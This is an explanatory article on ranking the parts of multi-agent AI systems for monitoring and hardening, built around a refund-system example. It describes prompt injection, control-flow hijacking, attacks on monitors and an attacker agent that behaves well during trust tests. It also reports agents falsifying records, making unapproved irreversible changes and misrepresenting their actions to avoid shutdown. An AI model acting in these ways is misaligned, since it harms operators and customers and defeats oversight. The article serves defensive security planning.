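# How to allocate monitoring and security effort across the parts of a multi-agent AI system

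## What a multi-agent system consists of, and why protection has to be rationed

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that divide a task, exchange messages, and share tools, memory and permissions. Fields that use such systems include financial trading, medical consultation and software development (Li, Domico et al., *MESA*, 2026). Dividing the work lets specialised agents combine evidence that no single agent holds in full. But because each agent works from what the others send, a mistake or an attack can spread from one agent to the next.

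The operator, meaning whoever runs the system and answers for it, has to protect the agents, the messages between them, the programs they call, the records they keep and the keys they hold. No operator can monitor or harden all of these equally, so some have to come first. Choosing which requires knowing what the parts of the system are and how harm spreads between them.

### The parts and how they fit together

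An agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step, it reads its instructions and whatever has arrived since the last step, including the result of any previous action, and then takes an action. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by three components: the language model, a profile (the standing instructions that give the agent its role, such as planner or coder) and a set of tools. The text the model reads at each step is its context, which has a limited length.

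A tool is a program that an agent can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment interface. The agent writes text to call the tool, and the tool carries out the action. Whatever the tool returns goes into the agent's context as text, which can contain instructions.

In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the pieces to worker agents and combines their results. A channel is a one-way connection over which one agent sends messages to another, so two agents that write to each other have two channels. The pattern of channels is the topology, and it strongly affects how many channels there are to protect. Five agents in a one-way chain have four channels, while five arranged as a hub, with the orchestrator in the middle, have eight. In a mesh, where every agent can write to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) channels, which makes 20 for five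 agents and 90 for ten.

Agents can also share information without messaging each other directly, by using shared memory that several of them read and write. MetaGPT, a framework that arranges agents like the staff of a software company, uses a shared message pool of this kind. If the memory persists between tasks, a false entry can influence tasks that begin long after it was written.

The remaining parts control what agents can do. A credential is a secret key or token that an agent uses to prove its identity to a service and get the permissions attached to that identity. Anyone who steals the credential can act as the agent. A sandbox is a closed environment where tools or code run without access to the rest of the system. A monitor is a program, a model or a person that checks messages or actions and can flag or block them. Monitors count as parts because they can be attacked too.

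### A refund system

Our running example is a customer-service system that Li and colleagues built for their experiments. It decides on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims using five agents, each with only the records or authority its role requires. The paper does not specify which agents may issue payments, so the table below fills in the permissions for refunds only, as a careful operator might set them.

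| Agent | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent | The customer's messages | Pass requests to the supervisor and send replies |
| Database agent | Customer and order records | Look up, report and update records |
| Policy agent | The refund rules | Report which rule applies |
| Supervisor (the orchestrator) | The other agents' reports | Approve or deny a refund and instruct the transaction agent |
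| Transaction agent | The supervisor's instruction | Pay, using the only payment credential |

Suppose a customer writes that her headphones have stopped working and she wants a refund. The customer-facing agent turns this into a request and sends it to the supervisor. The supervisor queries the database agent for the order and the policy agent for the refund rule. The results show that the headphones arrived 50 days ago and that refunds end 30 days after delivery. The supervisor denies the request, and the customer-facing agent passes the decision on to the customer. If the headphones had arrived last week, the supervisor would have instructed the transaction agent to issue the refund, and the transaction agent would have called the payment tool with its credential.

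### Attack, error and misbehaviour

A compromise is any state in which a part of the system works against the operator's intent. The definition is deliberately broad because an operator deciding what to protect cares first about what happens after a compromise, which often depends little on how it began. A compromise can begin in three ways.

The most familiar is an attack from outside. Language models add a route that older software lacks, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads and obeys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers can also steal credentials or tamper with tools. In one of the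 guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool attached to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad access to financial systems to change contracts and approve payments.

Agents can cause harm through ordinary error, without any attacker. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. In a chatbot the result is a wrong sentence, but Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that an agent acting on such output can make a mistaken financial transaction or corrupt a database. They also note that when a conversation exceeds the context limit, the software cuts the oldest text, which may include the agent's safety instructions. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a user-facing agent that misinterprets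 a harmless request and delegates an unsafe action to an agent with more privileges.

The model's own misbehaviour is harder to define. Here the agent pursues a goal by means that the operator would not accept, such as disabling security updates because its task is to maximise uptime and updates force a reboot. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case that came to light in August 2026, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The user got the booking, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. One could call this an error of interpretation, and the line between error and misbehaviour is often blurred. The guidance also warns of worse misbehaviour, in which agents misrepresent their own actions to avoid shutdown or constraint.

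In the headphones example, the order record could be wrong, giving the delivery as 10 days ago instead of 50. An attacker might have changed the date through a form that lets customers edit parts of their own records. The database agent might have copied the date from another order by mistake. Or, under instructions to get requests resolved quickly, it might have altered the date so that the request would pass. In each case, the database agent then reports 10 days, and the policy agent correctly reports the 30-day rule. The supervisor combines the two reports and approves the request, which is the right decision on the evidence it has. The transaction agent receives a genuine instruction from its proper sender and pays.

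Li and colleagues produced the same reversal experimentally by changing the database agent's message rather than the record, which turned a correct denial into an approval. This was possible because only the database agent sees the order records, so no other agent can check its report. Li and colleagues also found that later agents treated database reports as facts but were more sceptical of text from the customer. According to He and colleagues, most existing frameworks let agents act on the messages they receive without verifying them.

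### Why the health readings stay normal

Operators of ordinary software watch uptime, response times and error rates. None of these would change in the headphones case, because the servers ran, the database query succeeded and the payment went through at the usual speed. Budzyn and colleagues state that an agent can be fully compromised while conventional health metrics remain normal. In an example from Microsoft, untrusted outside content enters an agent's trusted context and the system registers no failures, errors or alerts.

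Health metrics miss this fault because they measure whether the software runs, and here the software worked but delivered a message with the wrong meaning. Audit logs can also mislead, because they record the wrong refund just as they would a correct one, as a payment by the transaction agent under its own valid identity.

Seeing more requires two kinds of records. Budzyn and colleagues distinguish application-level monitoring, which covers prompts, messages between agents, tool calls and outputs, from system-level monitoring, which covers the processes an agent starts, the files it reads or writes and its network traffic. A system-level alert can identify a suspicious action, but an operator has to link it to the application-level records to find out whether the action came from a legitimate request, an injected prompt or a hallucination. In the headphones case, even a perfectly linked log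 would only lead back to the order record. Catching the false date requires checking an independent source, such as the courier's tracking data, which adds expense.

### What checking costs

When a language model does the checking, each check requires another model run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduces an automatic check on its coding agent's actions, warns of a small effect on the cost and delay of each tool call. These effects add up over many channels and messages. In the customer-service system, Li and colleagues found that monitoring every channel took about four and a half times as many detector calls as monitoring a fifth of them.

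Monitors can also raise false alarms. According to the same Anthropic announcement, the check may occasionally block harmless actions. In the refund system, if a monitor wrongly blocks the database agent's report, the supervisor doesn't get the delivery date, and a customer with a good claim waits or is refused. Each added monitor creates another chance for this kind of error. Hardening also adds work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

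People cannot handle the rest, because agents can work faster than anyone can follow and their logs are long and repetitive. People also tire of approving requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see.

Protection can be rationed even under official advice to monitor everything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring all agent operations and placing security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. Recording everything takes much less effort than having a model or a person examine everything before it takes effect, and in the same guidance the agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to fit safeguards accordingly. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator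 who follows that advice strictly has less need to ration protection, though a refund system that pays out money is already close to the limit of what it allows.

### Exposure, criticality and authority

Three properties of a part decide how much protection it deserves, and people easily run them together.

Exposure is how easily an attacker can reach a part. The customer-facing agent is the most exposed, since anyone who can open a chat window can influence what it sends. Li and colleagues grade the other agents by what an attacker would need to influence them. An attacker can influence the database agent with write access to records that users control. Influencing the policy agent requires write access to a curated store of rules, which few outsiders have. An attacker can corrupt what the supervisor or the transaction agent sends only by intercepting internal traffic or taking over an internal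 agent.

Criticality is how much harm follows if a part is compromised, however unlikely the compromise is. The supervisor is the clearest example of a critical part, because a false approval from it leads straight to a payment. Li and colleagues tested a version of the system with the agents arranged in a ring. When they corrupted the outgoing channels of internal agents such as the supervisor, about 70% of the decisions that would otherwise have been right came out wrong. For the outgoing channels of the customer-facing and database agents, the figure was between 5 and 18%. The parts of that system that were easiest to reach were therefore not the ones that did the most damage, and an operator who guards only one of these groups leaves exposed either the parts where most attackers will start or the parts where a compromise does the most harm.

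Authority is what a part may do, such as read records, run code or pay money. The transaction agent has the most consequential authority in the refund system because only it can pay. The Australian Signals Directorate holds that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. That is true of the agent's own actions, but authority alone doesn't show how critical an agent is. The database agent cannot pay anyone, but a single false report from it can turn a refusal into a payment because agents with more authority act on what it sends.

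If the operator stops customers from editing their order records, the database agent becomes less exposed, but a false report from it would do as much harm as before. If the operator instead caps what the transaction agent may pay without a person's approval, this reduces the worst harm that agent can cause, and also the worst harm that other agents, including the database agent and the supervisor, can cause through it.

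## Listing the parts and grading each by the harm it could do

To decide what to protect first, an operator needs to list every part of the system and record what each one reads, writes and is allowed to do, and which outsiders can reach it. The operator then traces the worst outcome each part could cause and grades the part's criticality by how bad that outcome would be.

Engineers call this a criticality analysis, a method from safety engineering. Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018), in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, adapted it to information systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Analysts first work down from the organisation's goals to the workflows that serve them, then to the systems and components behind each workflow. They then work back up, tracing how a broken component would affect its system and the organisation's goals. This second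 pass picks up dependencies the first misses, such as one component that serves several systems.

In the refund system, the downward pass starts from the goal of paying valid claims and refusing the rest, and leads to the supervisor and the transaction agent. The upward pass might start from the web form where customers edit their order records and follow a false entry up to a wrong payment. An operator who made only the downward pass could easily overlook that form, because it belongs to the shop's website and people are unlikely to think of it as part of the refund system.

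### The five steps

A design diagram won't show every part, because some channels exist by accident. Any place where one part can write and another later reads is a channel, such as a free-text field in a record, a shared file, an error message or a log that an agent consults. A tool's description is also a channel. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent's choice.

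In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six kinds of crossing at which harm can move: something enters the system from outside, one agent sends another a message, an agent writes to memory that another will read, an agent delegates authority or uses it, several agents reach a joint decision, or a monitor steps in. The operator can use these as a checklist, asking where each one happens for each agent.

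The list can also go out of date while the system is running, since some agents create new agents to handle subtasks. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent not in it. It recommends a similar registry for components from outside suppliers.

The entry for each part should record what its credentials allow, which is often more than its task needs. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. In another, an update agent has write access to the whole file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The inventory should record that this agent can write to or delete any file,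 because "installs patches" would not reveal the danger.

For outside reach, Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start. An attacker may control content that the system reads, act as an ordinary user, control one of the agents, or control shared machinery such as the orchestrator, the memory store or the monitor. Reach describes exposure, so it doesn't change the grade, but the operator will need to know it when dividing up protection and can record it most easily while going through the parts.

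Tracing the worst outcome is the hardest step, because the harm often happens several parts away from the part being graded. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attack's impact depends on which agents the attacker can reach directly and on the authority and stored information the attacker can reach through them. They illustrate this with control-flow hijacking, in which text from outside enters through one agent and trusted agents relay it to another that is allowed to run code or send email. Each handoff looks valid on its own, so the violation shows only when someone follows the whole path.

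If the operator follows every path, though, every agent in the refund system gets the worst grade, because every message eventually leads to the payment tool. The operator can instead assume that one part is compromised and that all the others correctly handle what they receive. Under this rule, the supervisor would reject a false request from the customer-facing agent after checking the delivery date and the refund rule, but it would accept a false date from the database agent. The rule can underestimate harm, since a message from a compromised agent may contain instructions that take over the next agent too. Fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, can cover the cases the rule leaves out.

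Paulsen and colleagues also ask analysts to consider each way a part can go wrong. It may stop, run in an impaired or insecure way, do more than normal, or do something extra that nobody intended. If the transaction agent stops, customers wait for their money. If it does more than normal, it may pay the same refund twice, and if it does something unintended, it may pay a stranger. The worst of these outcomes determines the part's grade. Duration also matters, because a wrong refund rule costs far more over a month than over an afternoon.

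### The refund system, part by part

The table below applies the procedure to the refund system, using the permissions assumed earlier and the further assumption that the payment credential allows payments of any size to any account. It adds parts that a working deployment would probably have: a file of case notes that all the agents share, a tool that sends satisfaction surveys, a monitor that reads every message and can block it, and one supplier's language model that all five agents use.

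Grade 4 means a loss with no fixed limit. Grade 3 means wrong decisions or leaked data across many customers, grade 2 means harm to one customer or order at a time, and grade 1 means inconvenience.

| Part | Reads | Writes or may do | Who outside can reach it | Worst outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent | Customers' messages, decisions | Requests to the supervisor, replies | Anyone with a chat window | Asks many customers for their card details | 3 |
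| Database agent | All customer and order records | Reports, changes to records | Customers, through fields they can edit | Leaks or alters any record, wins refunds for invalid claims | 3 |
| Policy agent | Refund rules | Reports on which rule applies | Staff who edit the rules | Gets every late claim approved | 3 |
| Supervisor | The other agents' reports | Decisions, payment instructions | Nobody directly | Orders any payment | 4 |
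| Channel from supervisor to transaction agent | – | Carries payment instructions | Anyone who can intercept internal traffic | Carries a forged instruction | 4 |
| Transaction agent | The supervisor's instructions | Payments | Nobody directly | Pays any sum to any account | 4 |
| Payment credential | – | Authorises payments | Anyone who steals it | Allows the same payments without any agent | 4 |
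| Store of refund rules | – | Supplies rules to the policy agent | Staff who edit the rules | Gets every late claim approved | 3 |
| Order fields that customers can edit | – | Supply text to the database agent | Customers | Win a refund on the altered order | 2 |
| Shared case notes | – | Supply text to all agents | Customers, when an agent copies their words | Mislead later decisions about that customer | 2 |
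| Survey tool | A customer's address | Sends a survey, returns nothing | Nobody directly | Sends too many surveys | 1 |
| Monitor | Every message | Flags or blocks messages | Anyone whose words it reads | Lets a forged payment instruction through | 4 |
| Language model behind the agents | Everything the agents read | Everything the agents write | Its supplier | Turns all five agents at once | 4 |

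Paulsen and colleagues rank components partly by how much they help keep the system out of a bad state, so a monitor takes the grade of the most critical part it guards. Under the rule of one compromise at a time alone, it would get a low grade, because a broken monitor makes no payments by itself. The language model gets a 4 because the operator knows little about how it works inside. For such a component from a supplier, Paulsen and colleagues offer three options: learn more by other means such as extensive testing, obtain assurances in the contract, or assume that the component is critical and protect it accordingly.

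Six of the 13 parts have the top grade, which is too many for the grade to be much use. Paulsen and colleagues say the scoring method should be fine enough that only a fairly small number of components score high. Here, all six have the top grade because the payment credential is unlimited. If the payment provider allowed refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the order's price, all six would fall to grade 3. The provider's limit would then be the only part with grade 4, for the same reason the monitor has that grade now. This would be much better for the operator, who would have to get one small piece of ordinary software right instead of six parts that include two agents, a monitor and the language model.

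In their NIST report, Paulsen and colleagues say that a component should generally not have a higher grade than the most critical process it supports. This rule needs care when the components are agents, because it works only if the component can't affect other processes. Suppose the database agent supports only refunds, but its credential also opens the payroll records. If the agent were compromised, it could leak everyone's salary, and a grade capped at the importance of refunds would not reflect that harm. The cap is safe only once the operator has checked that each part's permissions match its purpose.

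They also let analysts adjust a grade for the protections already in place, so a vital component without any protection may score higher. If an operator allocates protection by grade, a well-guarded agent could get a lower grade, lose its guard at the next review, and then get a higher grade again. One of their scoring schemes avoids this problem by using two digits. The first, from 1 to 5, keeps the original grade, and the second, from 0 to 9, records what the later review found. The operator can then see how much harm a part could do separately from how well protected it is.

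### Single points of failure and faults between parts

A grade measures how bad a failure would be, but not whether anything else in the system would catch it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to find out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute. The analyst breaks a realistic task into steps, notes which agents depend on which, and looks for any capability that only one agent has, which they call a single point of failure. In the refund system, finding the delivery date is a single point of failure because only the database agent sees the order records. Adding a second database agent would not provide a real backup, because if the record were wrong, both agents would report the same false date.

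Reid and colleagues also show how an operator could quantify the consequences. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent orders materials for the larger number, and the production and shipping agents base their plans on it. Reid and colleagues propose planting this error in a simulation and adding up what it costs, then giving a manager the resulting plans and timing how long the manager takes to find the original mistake. The operator of the refund system could do the same by planting a false delivery date in a test copy. Reid and colleagues leave judgements of severity to each organisation, because these depend on what the system is for, so an operator would still need a grading scale alongside their method.

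A deeper problem with any list of parts is that some failures don't belong to one part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call these structural risks. In their scenario, a small flaw in orchestration makes agents keep replanning and handing over vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept. One agent picks a malicious outside tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. No one could have predicted the whole sequence from a single entry in an inventory.

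The agencies conclude that analysing components one by one is not enough, and they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An STPA analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of which part controls which. The analyst then asks how each control action could cause a loss if a controller gives it wrongly, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For example, if the transaction agent confirms a refund late, the supervisor may repeat its instruction to pay, and the customer gets two refunds even though both agents worked as designed. Grading the two agents separately would probably not reveal this problem. The analyst still needs an inventory of the parts and what they are allowed to do in order to draw the diagram, but the operator should examine the instructions between high-grade parts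 as well as the parts themselves.

### Integrity levels

Once the parts have grades, the operator has to decide what each grade requires. Safety engineers have long used integrity levels, which are grades that set how rigorously people must build and check a part. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels, based on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft.

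| Level | Worst effect | Target for failures of the aircraft function, per flight hour | Objectives the software must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Below 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Below 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
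| E | None | None | 0 |

The failure targets come from the guidance on certifying large aeroplanes and apply to a whole function, including its hardware. DO-178C sets objectives for how people develop and check the code, but gives no failure rate for software. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must verify more of the work.

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, use safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It sets a target for the probability that the function fails when needed or, for functions that work continuously, for the rate of dangerous failures.

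| Level | Probability of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

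The required SIL depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the plant's owner can tolerate an explosion once every 5,000 years. The valve must then cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2.

Aviation's way of grading carries over to agents quite well because it needs only an estimate of the worst consequence. The operator of a refund system can make that estimate without knowing how often anyone will attack it. The calculation behind SILs carries over badly because it needs dangerous events, such as excess pressure in a tank, to happen at a steady rate, and attackers look for weak points. If a monitor misses one attack in 100, an attacker who can try 100 times will probably get one through, and can then repeat the one that worked.

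For agents, grades are still only loosely tied to required safeguards. NIST sorts ordinary information systems into low, moderate and high impact and gives each level a baseline set of security controls. It is now developing control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls that tailor those baselines. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed overlays, including one for multi-agent systems, but the draft available there in October 2026 was an annotated outline for predictive AI. (The project changed its name that month, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The overlays may eventually save operators from choosing every control themselves. Until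 then, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance offers a rough scale for individual actions, with approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and by a person as well when they are high.

### Requirements that nobody can write out

The main objection to borrowing integrity levels concerns the rigour required at each grade. Testing alone cannot show that a function meets the most demanding targets. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Software standards therefore rely heavily on evidence about how people wrote and checked the code.

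Most of that evidence depends on written requirements. Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirement. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself. Developers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

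A language model breaks this chain in two places. Nobody can write a complete specification for many of the tasks that people give to agents, such as "Work out what the customer is complaining about." People use agents partly because they can handle such tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives among the features that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems.

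The chain also breaks where a requirement is clear. The operator can easily write "Refuse refunds more than 30 days after delivery" into the policy agent's instructions. But training adjusts all of a model's numerical weights together, and no particular group of them implements the 30-day rule in a way an inspector could check. Tests are weaker evidence too. Reid and colleagues note that a small change of wording or spelling can greatly alter an agent's performance, and that the same input can produce different actions because the model picks its words partly at random. An agent that correctly refuses a claim in one test may approve the same claim when the customer phrases it differently.

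The most practical response is to move the high-grade functions from the model into ordinary code. A few lines can block the payment if more than 30 days have passed since delivery. Developers can trace those lines to the requirement and test them at 30 and 31 days. The supervisor can still read the complaint and propose a refund, but it can no longer approve one that breaks the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises operators to set hard constraints that agents can't override.

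Moving the rule into code works for the second break in the chain, where the requirement is clear. It protects against a supervisor that ignores the rule, but not against false inputs. In the headphones case, the order record gave a false delivery date of 10 days ago, so the code would have subtracted correctly, found 10 days, and allowed the payment. The code's inputs therefore need protection at the same grade as the code itself.

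ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI in a similar way, by how much influence the AI has on a safety function. Level A1 covers AI that is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically. Level A2 covers AI that is part of the system but cannot make such decisions, such as a diagnostic aid. The B levels are for AI that engineers use only during development. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that may still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that is kept separate so that it cannot affect the safety function. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. The same approach can be applied to refunds, although they are not a safety function in the sense of these documents. A supervisor that approves payments on its own resembles A1, and one that sends proposals to a separate check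 resembles C, since it can still influence what the check receives.

Where no one can write the requirement, the operator has to rely on testing. Reid and colleagues advise combining several kinds of evidence, including simulations, records from real use and deliberate attacks, while gradually increasing the system's exposure to real consequences. Modest targets need a manageable number of trials. For example, about 3,000 independent trials without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the errors it is likely to encounter. This result is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the next attacker may use a method that the trials didn't include.

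The remaining option is to keep agents out of high-grade work altogether, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks. They recommend deploying agents in phases, starting with narrow access and close oversight, widening access and autonomy only when evaluations support it, and reducing them after failures. They also recommend mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own. Grades make this advice easier to apply because an operator can rule, for example, that no language model may fill a grade 4 part. The refund system would break that rule with its unlimited credential but meet it with the provider's limit.

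On balance, the objection is a reason to drop the numerical targets but keep the ranking. An operator still has good reason to spend more on the supervisor than on the survey tool, and to check the supervisor more strictly. But nobody can yet claim that a supervisor built on a language model meets level A or SIL 4, however much the operator spends on checking it.

### Common mistakes

The harm an agent could do depends on what it can reach, so grading agents by job title is a mistake. An inventory based on titles would put a scheduling assistant near the bottom, even if it had broad access. In one of the scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation adds an outside supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agents and gives it broad access at start-up without much review. An attacker who compromises the component can then use sensitive account functions,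 because the system relies on its earlier permission decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Operators also tend to leave the monitor off the list because they don't think of it as something that needs protection. Yang and colleagues count the monitoring and defence machinery among the components an attacker may control, and point out that the more a central monitor sees, the more damage it can do when it fails. They found little direct evidence on such attacks, so a high grade for the monitor rests more on reasoning about its position than on measured harm. That reasoning is still fairly strong, because a monitor built on a language model has to read the same hostile text as the agents it guards.

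The third mistake is to grade the system once and never regrade it. In the procurement scenario from the same joint guidance, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. The agent becomes more critical although nobody has changed it. Paulsen and colleagues tell analysts to set a period for which each grade remains valid and decide how they will notice changes in the meantime. A fixed period is probably not enough for agents. Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs retesting after a software update, and a new version of the model can change how every agent built on it behaves. Analysts should also review the grades whenever the system gains new permissions, tools, channels or sources of text, starting with the parts that the change can reach.

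Research offers little help with systems that change while they run. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the set of agents fixed, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new ones. An operator whose agents create other agents can't regrade by hand each time. A cautious default is to give every new agent the same grade as the agent that created it until someone has checked what the new one can reach.

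## Which agents matter most: place in the network, role and model strength

In the refund system, the supervisor and the transaction agent have grade 4 and the other three agents have grade 3. Those grades came from tracing paths by hand. Researchers have begun to test such judgements by compromising one agent in a working system and measuring how often the whole system then goes wrong.

Their results support two rules of thumb: protecting the orchestrator, because the other agents depend on it, and protecting the weakest agent that reads text outsiders can write, because an attack is most likely to succeed there. These can be different agents. Most of the experiments start with an agent that is already compromised, so they measure an agent's criticality but not how likely it is to be compromised.

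### Place in the network

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, put one attacker among six agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They compared a fully connected network, or mesh, with a star, in which five agents (the leaves) can exchange messages only with the sixth (the hub). The attacker was an ordinary agent that had been given a wrong answer and instructed to keep defending it. The other agents first answered alone, then revised their answers after reading their neighbours' messages.

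The researchers kept only the questions that all the other agents got right when no attacker was present, to separate the attacker's effect from ordinary mistakes. They then measured the share of the other agents' answers that started right and ended wrong. Across six language models and two sets of 100 questions, this share averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. The rates differed a lot between models, but the order stayed the same.

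The researchers explain this order with a model of influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people change their minds in groups. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round, the agent's opinion becomes a weighted average:

new opinion = *γ* × starting opinion + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current opinion + (1 − *α*) × neighbours' opinions]

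The last term is itself an average, weighted by how much attention the agent gives each neighbour. The agent's stubbornness, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 for how firmly it holds to the opinion it started with, and *α* is how slowly it moves away from its current opinion. The attacker has a *γ* of 1, so nothing the others write changes its answer. It doesn't need to be more capable or have a better reputation than they do.

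If the other agents have no stubbornness, a single attacker eventually brings them all to its answer from anywhere in the network, and its place affects only how long that takes. If they are somewhat stubborn, the discussion settles on a mixture of opinions, and the attacker's place determines its share. Suppose each of the other agents ends with an opinion that is 40% its own starting opinion and 60% what it hears, and gives all its neighbours equal attention. The formulas of Abedini and colleagues then put the attacker's share of the group's average opinion at 67% from the hub, 36% in the fully connected network and 26% from a leaf, counting the attacker's own opinion as one of the six. These shares are close to the measured success rates partly by luck, because a share of opinion and a success rate are different quantities.

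The hub has this advantage because the leaves receive messages only from it. An attacker at a leaf must first shift the hub's opinion, which four uncompromised leaves also influence, and any effect is weaker by the time the hub passes it on. With the same numbers, an attacker at the hub already accounts for more than half of the average opinion. An attacker at a leaf would need 97% of the hub's attention to do the same, and an attacker in the fully connected network would need 44% of every agent's attention.

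In the model, adding good agents dilutes an attacker at a leaf or in a fully connected network, whose share shrinks towards zero as the group grows, provided the others spread their attention evenly. An attacker at the hub keeps at least a 60% share in the example, however many leaves the operator adds. When the researchers varied the group from four to eight agents, larger groups generally resisted better, but the hub still had an advantage, so the orchestrator needs protection even when the operator adds more workers.

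The model explained 85 to 98% of the variation in the agents' opinions in the recorded discussions, depending on the language model. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77 to 97%.

The experiment differs from most orchestrated systems in two ways that matter for ranking. First, its outcome is what the other agents end up believing. In the refund system, the outcome is the supervisor's decision, so a compromised supervisor determines it even if all the workers disagree. Second, each of the six agents in the experiment could work out an answer alone. In the refund system, the database agent is also a leaf, but only it knows the delivery date, so the supervisor has no initial opinion that could lead it to reject a false date. The low figure for leaves therefore probably understates the harm from a worker that is the only source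 of a fact.

Abedini and colleagues also tested whether an operator can reduce an attacker's influence by giving each agent a trust score based on its record. The agents answered ten warm-up questions with known answers, and each agent's score then appeared beside its messages to the others. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success from 0.22 to 0.03. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and began attacking afterward, its success rose to 0.61. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions reduced that to 0.08. With GPT-5 mini, the same updates reduced this kind of attacker's success only from 0.83 to 0.35, still above the 0.19 without scores. A good record is therefore weak grounds for giving an agent less protection, especially if the agent could tell when it was being tested.

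Hubs also matter in much larger groups. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a naming game. In each turn, two neighbouring agents each choose one of two words, and both score if they choose the same one. The researchers took a population that had settled on one word and added committed agents, which always use the other. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical fraction for two networks, one in which a few agents have far more neighbours than the rest and one in which most agents have a similar number.

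| Network | Committed agents at the hubs | Placed at random | At the least connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

In every condition on these two networks, placing committed agents at the hubs required no more of them than placing them at random, and random placement required no more than using the least connected positions. The exact figures are less useful to most operators than this ordering. In a network of 10,000 agents, 2.6% means 260 compromised agents, and the experiment doesn't show how to scale this down to a team of five. The simulated agents also followed response probabilities taken from four older models, and their task of choosing between two words is much simpler than handling a refund.

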